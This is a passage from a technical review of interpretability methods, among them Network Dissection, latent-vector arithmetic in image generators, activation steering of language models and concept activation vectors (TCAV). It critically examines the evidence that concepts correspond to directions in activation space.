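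A simple control would have mixed three kinds of image sets: the top images for units, the top images for random directions, and images drawn at random. Raters would then have judged whether each set had a theme, without knowing its origin. The sets drawn at random would have shown how often people see a theme where there is none. Ratings on a scale would also have tested Ryan Tibshirani's suggestion at the meeting that the images for single units might be more prototypical.

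For the digits, even this would not have been enough to attribute the theme to the trained layer. If we take the dot product of each image's raw pixels with a random pattern, the highest-scoring digits will have ink where the pattern is positive, so they will tend to share strokes. One would also have to select images using raw pixels or an untrained network and show that the results look less coherent.

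### Counting the concepts that units detect

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored interpretability instead of judging it by eye. Its default assumption, based on the finding of Szegedy and colleagues, was that most directions correspond to an interpretable concept. The alternative was that training produces a special basis in which concepts line up with single units.

A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same filter all over an image, so it produces a coarse map of activations. Bau and colleagues computed these maps for Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each unit they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged each map to the size of the image, marked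 the region above the threshold and compared it with the labelled region for each concept. The score is the intersection over union,

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region),

with each count summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. The measure for a whole layer is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

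At the threshold of 0.04, a concept that covers as many pixels as the unit's marked region needs to share only about 8 per cent of its area with that region. Two unrelated regions of this size would share about 0.5 per cent, so the required match is about fifteen times better than chance. Picking the best of 1,197 concepts makes lucky matches more likely, but human raters provide a partial check. Among the units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

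Bau and colleagues ran the rotation test on the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They drew a random rotation matrix Q, replaced each activation vector f(x) with Qf(x), and scored the 256 new coordinates as they had scored the units. The new coordinates were as likely as the units to match a concept by chance, so they provided the kind of baseline that the 2013 experiment lacked. The number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if concepts were equally common in all directions. Partial rotations caused smaller falls, which grew with the amount of rotation.

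In a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number fell in both. They also showed that the rotation loses no useful information. Because it comes after the ReLU, the next layer can undo it by applying the inverse of Q. When they retrained the later layers from scratch, the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

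One of their examples, for the concept "head", is relevant to Shalizi's objection. The top images for a rotated coordinate looked highly consistent, but its score over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. A direction can therefore seem meaningful if we see only the images that activate it most.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested whether later layers also depend more on single units than on random directions. They removed units from trained classifiers one at a time. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of place only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For comparison, they removed random directions by rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating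 back. This did less damage to the worst-affected classes than removing units did.

### Is the activation function responsible?

If the ReLU makes single units special, rotating a layer should reduce interpretability less where there is no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction with the scoring method from *Network Dissection*. In a standard ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, the number of interpretable units fell as they rotated the layer. In a version they trained without the ReLU at the output of each block of layers, the number stayed constant under rotation. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point, the number rose.

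This supports the explanation, but the two networks without the final activation function had far fewer interpretable units in any basis. Removing the function therefore mostly reduced the number of detectors that a change of basis could eliminate, rather than making random directions as meaningful as units had been.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses new activation functions that single out directions other than the coordinate axes, and finds that activation vectors cluster around those directions after training. This is good evidence that the activation function determines where activations gather, although clustering alone doesn't show that a direction matches a human concept. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) offers a possible link between clustering and concepts. It finds that units which tend to be active when others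 are inactive are more interpretable, and if a ReLU leaves only one unit active, the activation vector lies exactly on that unit's axis.

An activation function does not guarantee that individual units will be interpretable. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of interpretable units in AlexNet while slightly raising its accuracy. Networks also do not all learn the same basis. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and matched their units one to one as well as possible. The correlation between matched units barely improved as the networks became wider, and for most widths it was lower than between two untrained networks.

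### What the rotation test leaves open

The fall of 80 per cent refutes the claim that all directions are equally meaningful, at least if "meaningful" means matching a concept in Broden. It does not show that only single units are meaningful. If "striped" corresponded to a particular combination of five units, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it, because in 256 dimensions even the closest of the 256 rotated axes would usually be about 80 degrees away. Bau and colleagues noted that concepts often align with combinations of several units. They scored single units because they wanted to measure how far the network had separated its concepts.

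Some combinations of neurons are meaningful by construction. An image classifier usually computes a linear score for each class from the activations in its last hidden layer. The weights for each class define the direction the network uses to score it, and training doesn't require that direction to align with any single neuron.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) also provides evidence from an earlier layer, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. Of the layer's 512 units, the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four were removed, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.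 No single unit represents "ski resort" here, so a weighted sum of several units is a more plausible candidate for the concept. Some single units are also poor candidates because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

### Motivation without evidence

Word embeddings gave Szegedy and colleagues a motive for their work on image classifiers but very little evidence for its conclusion. They took their method of selecting images from earlier work on vision, and their experiment would have been just as strong if they had not cited the work on word embeddings. The result about words could have made theirs more probable only if whatever produced it was also present in image classifiers. The property they singled out in word vectors was freedom to rotate, which a layer that applies a ReLU lacks. Their own experiment was not a proper independent test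 either, since a random collection of images might have passed it.

Another group ran the new test more than three years later, and the prediction it tested failed. Both studies were still later used to support concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to examples of a chosen concept. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because such a vector requires only that some combination of units be meaningful, which the rotation test did not rule out.

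## Adding a vector to change what a model generates

In 2015 researchers began to test whether adding a vector makes a concept appear in the pictures a network generates. Neither the analogy questions nor the experiments on image classifiers tested this. By 2023 others were doing something similar with language models.

### Arithmetic with faces

An image generator converts a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The latent space is the space of all such vectors. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, researchers train the generator alongside a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. They choose the latent vectors at random and don't assign a meaning to any of the numbers.

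Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, described DCGAN, a design that made generative adversarial networks easier to train. They trained one on about 350,000 faces from the web. It generated each face from a latent vector of 100 numbers. They cited king − man + woman from the work on word embeddings and looked for the same structure in the latent space. They chose generated faces with certain properties and did arithmetic on their latent vectors. For example, smiling woman minus neutral woman plus neutral man produced a smiling man.

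The results were unstable when each term was a single face, but consistent when each term was the average of three faces. Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from averages of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding different amounts of it to random latent vectors turned the heads in the generated images. This vector could be used on any face, whereas an analogy gives one answer.

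The evidence was a few pictures, with no success rate. But the experiment avoided one weakness of the word analogies. The generator produced a picture directly from the computed point, so there was no search for a nearest neighbour and no rule against returning an input. The picture for "neutral man" served as a baseline because it showed the result without the offset.

Averaging helps because two women differ in much more than their smiles, and the accidental differences partly cancel. Some of the improvement may also have come from keeping the result close to the latent vectors that the generator was trained on, which has nothing to do with concepts. If each number in a latent vector is uniform between −1 and 1, its variance is 1/3. Combining three independent vectors as A − B + C raises the variance to 1, and about a third of the numbers then fall outside the range used in training. If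 A, B and C are each the average of three vectors, the variance is 1/3 again, and only about 8 per cent of the numbers fall outside the range.

Radford and colleagues also tried the same arithmetic directly on pixels. The result was a blur of overlapping faces, because the faces did not line up. The arithmetic therefore needs suitable coordinates, but these don't have to come from a neural network. In *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (1999), Blanz and Vetter matched laser scans of heads point by point, so that the tip of the nose, for instance, had the same place in every scan's list of numbers. They used hand-assigned labels to compute vectors for attributes such as gender and fullness of face, and added these to other faces. This was fourteen years before word2vec, so editing images by adding vectors has an origin independent of word embeddings.

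Radford and colleagues also intervened in a hidden layer, this time in a network that generated pictures of bedrooms. They marked 52 windows by hand in a sample of 150 pictures and fitted a logistic regression to predict from the layer's activations whether a position was on a window. They removed all 200 feature maps with positive weights. Most windows disappeared, and doors or mirrors often replaced them. But some of the 200 maps may have had nothing to do with windows, like the second coordinate in the two-dimensional example. Removing 200 other maps, chosen at random, would have shown how specific the effect was.

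In *GANspection*, Ayyubi (2019) repeated the face arithmetic with the released DCGAN network and found the pictures too poor to judge with confidence. An attempt to add glasses to a woman produced only "some semblance" of them. With PgGAN, a later network that makes much sharper pictures, the arithmetic transferred a smile from women to men and brown, curly hair from men to women, though the evidence was again a few pictures.

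Radford and colleagues took their hypothesis and the form of their experiment from work on word embeddings, but their evidence was new. The results for words gave little reason to expect similar results for faces. Theories of word embeddings explain the offsets between word vectors by how often words occur together, and the random numbers fed into an image generator are not based on any such statistics.

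### Attribute vectors from labelled photographs

A variational autoencoder can find the latent vector of a given photograph, which a GAN has no built-in way to do. Its encoder turns an image into a latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into an image. Training keeps the latent vectors close to a normal distribution. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) combined this design with a GAN and computed vectors for visual attributes from labelled photographs.

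Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, used the same recipe and cited both DCGAN and king − man + woman. They took photographs from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They encoded 1,000 faces with glasses and 1,000 without, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is an attribute vector v, and the edit replaces a latent vector z with

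z + αv,

where α sets the strength. Increasing α from 0 to 1 gradually added glasses to a face, and a smile vector worked in the same way. Hou and colleagues reported that other features of the face stayed the same, but again on the evidence of example pictures.

An attribute vector contains every average difference between the two sets of photographs, including unwanted ones. In *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), White pointed out that the labels for smiling and gender are correlated in CelebA, so a smile vector also changes how feminine a face looks. Suppose a smile adds s to the latent vector, and being a woman instead of a man adds g. If 70 per cent of the smiling faces and 50 per cent of the others are women, the attribute vector is s + 0.2g. White corrected this by repeating photographs from the smaller groups until both sets had the same balance of men and women, which leaves only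 s. The correction works only for properties that someone has labelled.

The same problem affects comparisons between attribute vectors. Hou and colleagues computed vectors for 13 attributes and found, for example, that the one for "attractive" correlated positively with makeup and negatively with "male" and grey hair. They saw this as consistent with human interpretation, but such correlations can come from the photographs alone. In the example above, if s and g are equally long and at right angles, and half the photographs show a smile, the uncorrected vectors for smiling and for being a woman have a cosine similarity of about 0.39, even though the network keeps the two properties completely separate. The bias can be small in practice. The smile vector of Hou and colleagues was almost uncorrelated with most other attributes, although they did not balance the photographs.

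VanRullen and Reddy (2018), in *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks*, applied attribute vectors to brain research. Their smile vector, computed from 1,000 smiling and 1,000 unsmiling faces, made faces smile when added and frown when subtracted. For each of four people, they fitted a linear map between the latent vectors of about 8,000 faces and scans of the person's brain while viewing them. Using the map on a new scan, they could identify which of two faces the person had seen 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for a map based on principal components. They also used the "male" vector to look for the parts of the brain most sensitive to gender. The map's accuracy is evidence that the latent space usefully describes what people see, but neither that accuracy nor the success of editing pictures with the vector shows that the brain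 has a gender direction.

In *InterFaceGAN* (2020), Shen, Yang and colleagues found editing directions with classifiers instead. One of them, Bolei Zhou, had also co-written *Network Dissection*. They used an automatic system to label generated faces, trained a linear classifier on the latent vectors for each attribute, and moved latent vectors along the classifier's normal. They measured how well each classifier separated faces it had not been trained on, and how far editing one attribute changed others. To edit attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, they used the direction

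n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two normals, each of length 1. This is the operation that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to remove gender from word vectors. It addresses entanglement between the directions, whereas White's correction addresses correlation between the labels.

### Why edits of random latent vectors are easy to get right

In the latent space of a GAN, the normal of a classifier and the mean difference should be much closer in direction than they are in a hidden layer, because the latent vectors usually vary equally in all directions. If they do, the normal that Fisher's linear discriminant analysis finds is exactly parallel to the mean difference.

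This equal spread also makes it easy to change an attribute. Suppose the latent vectors of a generator follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Let d be the mean latent vector of the pictures with some property minus the mean of those without it, and let p be the share of pictures with the property. Now move every latent vector a small step ε along d. The share of pictures with the property rises by approximately

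εp(1 − p)|d|².

This is positive unless d is zero, because the step makes latent vectors with a large dot product with d more common, and these vectors disproportionately produce pictures with the property. This result follows from Stein's identity and holds for any property and any generator, however complicated the relation between them.

So if an attribute vector makes smiles more common on average, that is only weak evidence of how the generator represents smiling. It does rule out some possibilities, such as a generator that produces a smile whenever the first two latent numbers have the same sign, because then the two means would be equal and d would be zero. The evidence would be stronger if the same vector added a smile to nearly every face, still worked over long distances, and changed nothing else. The early papers included pictures that suggest all three, but did not measure them.

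The formula applies to a GAN's latent vector because researchers choose that vector at random and the whole generated image depends on it. It does not apply to a hidden layer, where activations are neither random nor equally spread and the mean difference may have no effect on later layers. An edit that works in a hidden layer is therefore more informative than one that works on the latent vector.

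Many newer image generators start with a text prompt and turn noise into a picture over many steps, so no single short vector determines the result. FluxSpace, which Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag presented in 2025, edits pictures by changing activations inside such a generator. It uses a prompt that describes the desired change, so it doesn't need labelled photographs. Researchers had been using pairs of prompts in a similar way to edit the output of language models since about 2023.

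### Steering a language model with two prompts

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a transformer, the usual design for large language models, each token has an activation vector that passes through all the layers. Each layer adds something to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The model uses the final vector to predict the next token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, a four-step method for changing the residual stream.

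1. Choose a pair of prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", token by token, and multiply the result by a coefficient c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations of its first tokens at the same layer, and let the model continue.

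The method needs only one pair of prompts and no training. After "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful". Turner and colleagues report that they tried various prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, and that they show the most compelling of three outputs for each. They also list some vectors that failed.

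The method has to work when c is 1 and the user's prompt is "Hate", because adding the difference turns the prompt's activations into exactly those for "Love". This would be true of any network, whatever its representations were like, so the evidence about directions comes from using the same vector on other prompts.

For their most detailed tests, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings" and added the resulting vector to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, the vector lowered perplexity for sentences about weddings and left it about the same for others. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly related to weddings. The vector also had a negligible effect on the model's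 answers to almost 30,000 factual questions, which is evidence that it did not broadly damage the model.

They also varied the layer at which they added the vector. Layer 6 of 48 worked best, with more than 90 per cent of the outputs containing words about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The vector was already effective at the first layer, where the activations are little more than word vectors. Adding to them is close to the arithmetic of word embeddings, applied to the start of the prompt. The model may then write about weddings for much the same reason as it would if the user had typed "wedding". The vector would still have a real effect, but that effect would not require the model to form a direction for weddings in its later layers.

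Turner and colleagues later added experiments with OPT and LLaMA-3, two larger models from Meta. In one experiment, the model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment, and a separate classifier judged the result. The table gives the success rates and disfluency. Disfluency is the perplexity of the output according to another model, so lower is better.

| Model | Desired change | Success without steering | Success with steering | Disfluency without steering | Disfluency with steering |
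|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT | positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3 | negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA-3 | positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Steering increased the success rate in every case but made the text somewhat less fluent. Turner and colleagues claim the best result of any method for turning negative reviews positive, but this depends on the newer LLaMA-3. A method that adjusts token probabilities instead of activations scored 62.4 per cent with OPT, although its text was far less fluent. Ordinary prompting scored only 36.5 per cent with OPT, below the unmodified model, so steering isn't equivalent to the prompts in this comparison. Steering had a smaller effect on toxic language, lowering the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114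 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3.

Turner and colleagues argue that these results are stronger evidence for linear features than a probe could provide, because they show that the model uses the information. Showing this does require an intervention, but the experiments show only that the model responds to the added vector, which contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts. The wedding vector, for example, also contains whatever distinguishes a word from a blank space. A successful edit does not show which part of the vector was responsible, or whether the model ever uses that vector to represent the concept when no one has added it.

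### How often steering fails

An average can also hide many cases in which steering has the wrong effect. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) computed each vector from the mean difference in activations over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of from a single pair. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that these vectors often moved individual answers in the wrong direction. Joschka Braun looked for the cause in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen.

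Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For 250 questions per set, he added each answer in turn to the prompt, recorded the activations at the answer and subtracted one from the other. The steering vector is the mean of these differences. He then tested it on 500 other questions. The measure was the change in

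m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. Steering fails on a question if it lowers m.

Steering worked on average, but it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours are easier to steer. One is how closely the individual activation differences align with the steering vector, measured by average cosine similarity. The other is how far apart the activations for the two answers lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Steering had larger effects and failed on fewer questions for behaviours where both were high.

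The differences agreed only modestly, even for the behaviours that were easiest to steer. Braun divided the length of each difference by the length of the mean difference. This ratio would be 1 if all the differences were equally long and pointed the same way, and it grows as they cancel each other out. It was around 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. If the differences were equally long, their average cosine similarity with the mean would be 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest, which correspond to typical angles of about 60 degrees and more than 75. The typical angle between the ten gender offsets and their shared axis was about 39 degrees. A single vector therefore describes most individual pairs poorly, although the differences have something in common even for the hardest behaviours, since 500 unrelated vectors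 would give a ratio of about 22.

Braun also trained classifiers on the same activations, and they separated the two answers completely, even for behaviours that steering barely changed. But he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activation vectors he had trained them on, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifiers had found the behaviour, or that the activations contained information about it that the steering vector lacked.

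Braun also tested whether better training prompts would help. He made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five examples of it. None was clearly best, and the answers to between 29 and 43 per cent of the questions still moved the wrong way. Some of the new prompts produced differences that agreed much better with each other, so that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector. If poor agreement caused the failures, these vectors should have been more reliable. One explanation is that an instruction has the same effect on every pair, which increases the agreement without improving how well the vector describes the behaviour. Braun acknowledges that his findings are correlations, and suspects that the failures occur because some behaviours have no simple linear representation.

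The seven vectors for the same behaviour also pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet had similar effects on average. A cosine similarity of 0.07 means an angle of about 86 degrees, and two vectors that far apart can't both be *the* direction of a behaviour. They could still share a small component that produces the effect. If this component were about a quarter of the length of each vector and the remaining parts were at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity would be about 0.07. But the vectors often succeeded on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. This suggests that the vectors did not all change the answers in the same way.

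These results cover one model and questions with two fixed answers. Tan and colleagues had tested a second model, from a different company, and found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both. They also traced some of the failures to the models' preference for particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes". This resembles the problem with smiles and gender in CelebA, but here the bias persisted even when the training data contained both answers equally often.

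### What language models inherited

Turner and colleagues cite word2vec and the smile vectors of Larsen and White as precedents. The documented link to image editing consists of that citation and a similar method of subtracting one vector from another and adding the result elsewhere. Other work influenced them more closely. They took the term "steering vector" from Subramani and colleagues (2022), who had used optimisation to search for such vectors, and three members of Turner's team had previously worked on controlling a network that solves mazes.

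Activation Addition did not keep all the controls used in the earlier work. It used a single pair of prompts, whereas Hou and colleagues had averaged across 2,000 photographs and White had balanced the photographs. Two short prompts are better matched than two photographs of different people, but a single pair gives no way to average out the remaining differences. Panickssery and colleagues returned to averaging a year later.

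Turner and colleagues tested their claim much more thoroughly than the early work on editing faces had. They counted successes, compared their method with others and looked for side effects. Their evidence does not depend on the results with faces. Those results also gave little reason to expect success with language models, because they owed a good deal to latent vectors that are random and spread equally in all directions. The vectors in a language model's hidden layers do not have this property.

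## Concept activation vectors

Attribute vectors and steering vectors change what a network produces. Between the introduction of these two methods, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed using a direction to explain a network's decision in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They asked, for example, whether stripes matter when an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra". The classifier may have no label for stripes, so the user defines the concept with example photographs. The method uses these to compute a direction, called the concept activation vector (CAV). Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then measures how the score for "zebra" changes with a small movement along that direction.

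### From example photographs to a score

The method needs a trained network, one of its layers, and three sets of photographs: examples of the concept, random photographs, and examples of the class under study.

1. Run the concept photographs and the random photographs through the network and record their activation vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its normal v, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept's side, is the CAV.
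3. For each zebra photograph x, compute the gradient g(x) of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the logit rises as one activation increases.
4. Compute the directional derivative S(x) = g(x) · v, which is the rate at which the logit rises as the whole activation vector moves along v.
5. Count the zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.

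Suppose the layer has two units and the classifier for stripes gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows invented gradients for five zebra photographs. Its last column uses (0.6, 0.8), a direction the classifier might have given with different random photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
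| C | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| D | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| E | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

With the first direction, four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photographs D and E count equally, although the derivative for D is fifteen times as large. The second direction is only 16 degrees from the first, but with it the derivative for E becomes negative and the score falls to 0.6.

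Linear probing would end after step 2. The later steps measure whether the output is sensitive to the direction, which was new in work on concept directions in image classifiers. They test only a limited form of the writing claim, because a derivative predicts the effect of a very small addition to the activations, and a larger one may have a different effect. The direction still comes from a classifier, which is a tool for reading.

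### The test for meaningless directions

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure many times, typically 500, with new random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value for a direction that favours neither outcome. If the 500 scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, for instance, then

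t = (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.1/√500) ≈ 45,

which is far beyond what chance would produce. In one layer of a classifier called GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras until this test eliminated it. *Network Dissection* had compared all of a layer's units with random axes, but this was a test that users could apply to any single direction they defined.

The test does not rule out bias in the concept photographs, because each run draws new random photographs but keeps the same concept photographs. If most of the striped objects were photographed outdoors, every run will produce a direction that partly represents "outdoors", and the scores will be consistent for that reason.

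Even a meaningless concept can pass the test. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random photographs, and each run uses the mean difference between them and 50 new random photographs as the direction. In the last layer before the logits, the gradient for a class is the same for every photograph, so a run scores 1 if the concept photographs have the higher average along the gradient and 0 if the new ones do. Over many runs, the average score is the share of random sets with a lower average than the concept set. Since the concept set is random too, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and a threshold of p < 0.025, the test rejects 0.5 unless the average score is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the meaningless concept passes about nine times in ten.

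A stricter test would calculate the same average for many fixed random "concepts" and check whether the average for stripes falls outside the range of those averages. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) goes part of the way by using the average score of random CAVs as the baseline instead of assuming 0.5.

### Captions, saliency maps and eye disease

Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers, and many of the results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Other results pointed to biases, such as a high score for the concept "female" in the class "apron". But such scores are hard to check without knowing independently what the network relies on.

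They therefore created a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the caption, the picture or both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the score rose as the captions became less reliable.

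This is the paper's best evidence that the score tracks what a network uses. But the standard of comparison is approximate, because a network that performs well without captions may still rely on them when they are present.

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to study saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision. They showed such maps to 50 people recruited online, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The participants never saw a TCAV score, so the study shows that saliency maps can mislead people, but not that people would understand TCAV better.

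The medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The score is a plausible explanation for the mistakes, but Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation by changing the network or the images. If the aneurysms often occur with other signs, the direction for aneurysms may also reflect those signs.

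### The grounds for expecting a direction

To justify treating a concept such as stripes as a direction, Kim and colleagues write that their approach is "supported by recent work using local linearity" and cite four papers. Local linearity means that the output changes roughly in proportion to a small enough change in the activations. This is a reason to take a derivative, but it holds for almost any network and does not imply that one vector represents stripes in every photograph.

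Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers of image networks to predict the classes that the networks were learning to recognise. Their results are evidence that linear classifiers can read those classes from hidden layers, but not that they can read concepts a user defines later. Raghu and colleagues (2017) developed a way to compare layers by finding combinations of neurons that correlate strongly across them. Their work suggests that combinations can be a better unit of analysis than single neurons, though it does not link the combinations to human concepts. Justin Gilmer co-wrote both that paper and the one on TCAV.

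The other two papers are Szegedy and colleagues', which reported an experiment with random directions, and *Network Dissection*, whose rotation test contradicted that experiment but did not rule out CAVs. Kim and colleagues' significance test assumes that directions learned from random photographs are meaningless, a poor assumption if Szegedy and colleagues had been right. Kim and colleagues also say *Network Dissection* shows that simple linear classifiers can learn meaningful directions. Its rotation test did not show this, because it did not fit a direction to any concept.

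Kim and colleagues mention word vectors and image generators only as parallels. For word vectors they cite the second word2vec paper, which gives no particular reason to expect a direction for stripes in an image classifier. In the acknowledgements, they name a closer influence, Nicholas Carlini's work on training linear classifiers to recognise concepts that are not among a network's labels. They thus took motivation from word embeddings and a method from work on classifiers, but had to find evidence for TCAV's directions in their own experiments.

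### Unstable votes

Changing the random photographs changes the CAV and can therefore change the score, as in the zebra example. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this in experiments on images, text and tabular data.

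The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way. If the true derivative for a photograph is zero, the estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, however small the error becomes. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stayed about the same as N grew. They therefore recommend dividing the available random photographs among several runs and averaging the scores. With 2,000 photographs in total, the variance of the average fell as they increased the number of runs.

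Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. Smaller sets make each CAV noisier, so photographs with a truly positive derivative more often get a negative one, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They propose using all the examples for a single CAV and replacing the yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x)/τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative due to the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If τ is 0.4 for photograph E, its vote changes from 0.69 to 0.31 between the two directions, instead of from 1 to 0. Under their assumptions, this vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

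The two recommendations are compatible, because averaging over several runs helps if the votes remain yes or no, and Schnoor and colleagues drop the yes-or-no votes. Both papers deal only with random error. If nearly all the striped objects are outdoors, a larger sample of random photographs will only give a more stable estimate of a direction that mixes stripes with outdoor scenes.

### Classifier normals and mean differences

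A more basic objection is that a classifier's normal may not be the concept's direction. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the best classifier gave a negative weight to a coordinate that the concept did not change. If a class score rises with that coordinate and depends on nothing else, the derivative along the normal is negative for every input. The TCAV score is then 0, which suggests that the concept always counts against the class, although it has no effect. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) constructed a similar case in *Navigating Neural Space* and showed that the measured sensitivity depended on the angle of unrelated noise.

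Pahde and colleagues' alternative, the pattern-CAV, uses the covariance of each activation with the concept label. For yes-or-no labels, it points in the same direction as the difference between the mean activations for examples with and without the concept. The idea comes from Haufe and colleagues' work on brain signals. To test the pattern-CAV, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin, and took the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, the pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than the normal to the classifier's boundary. The normal was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

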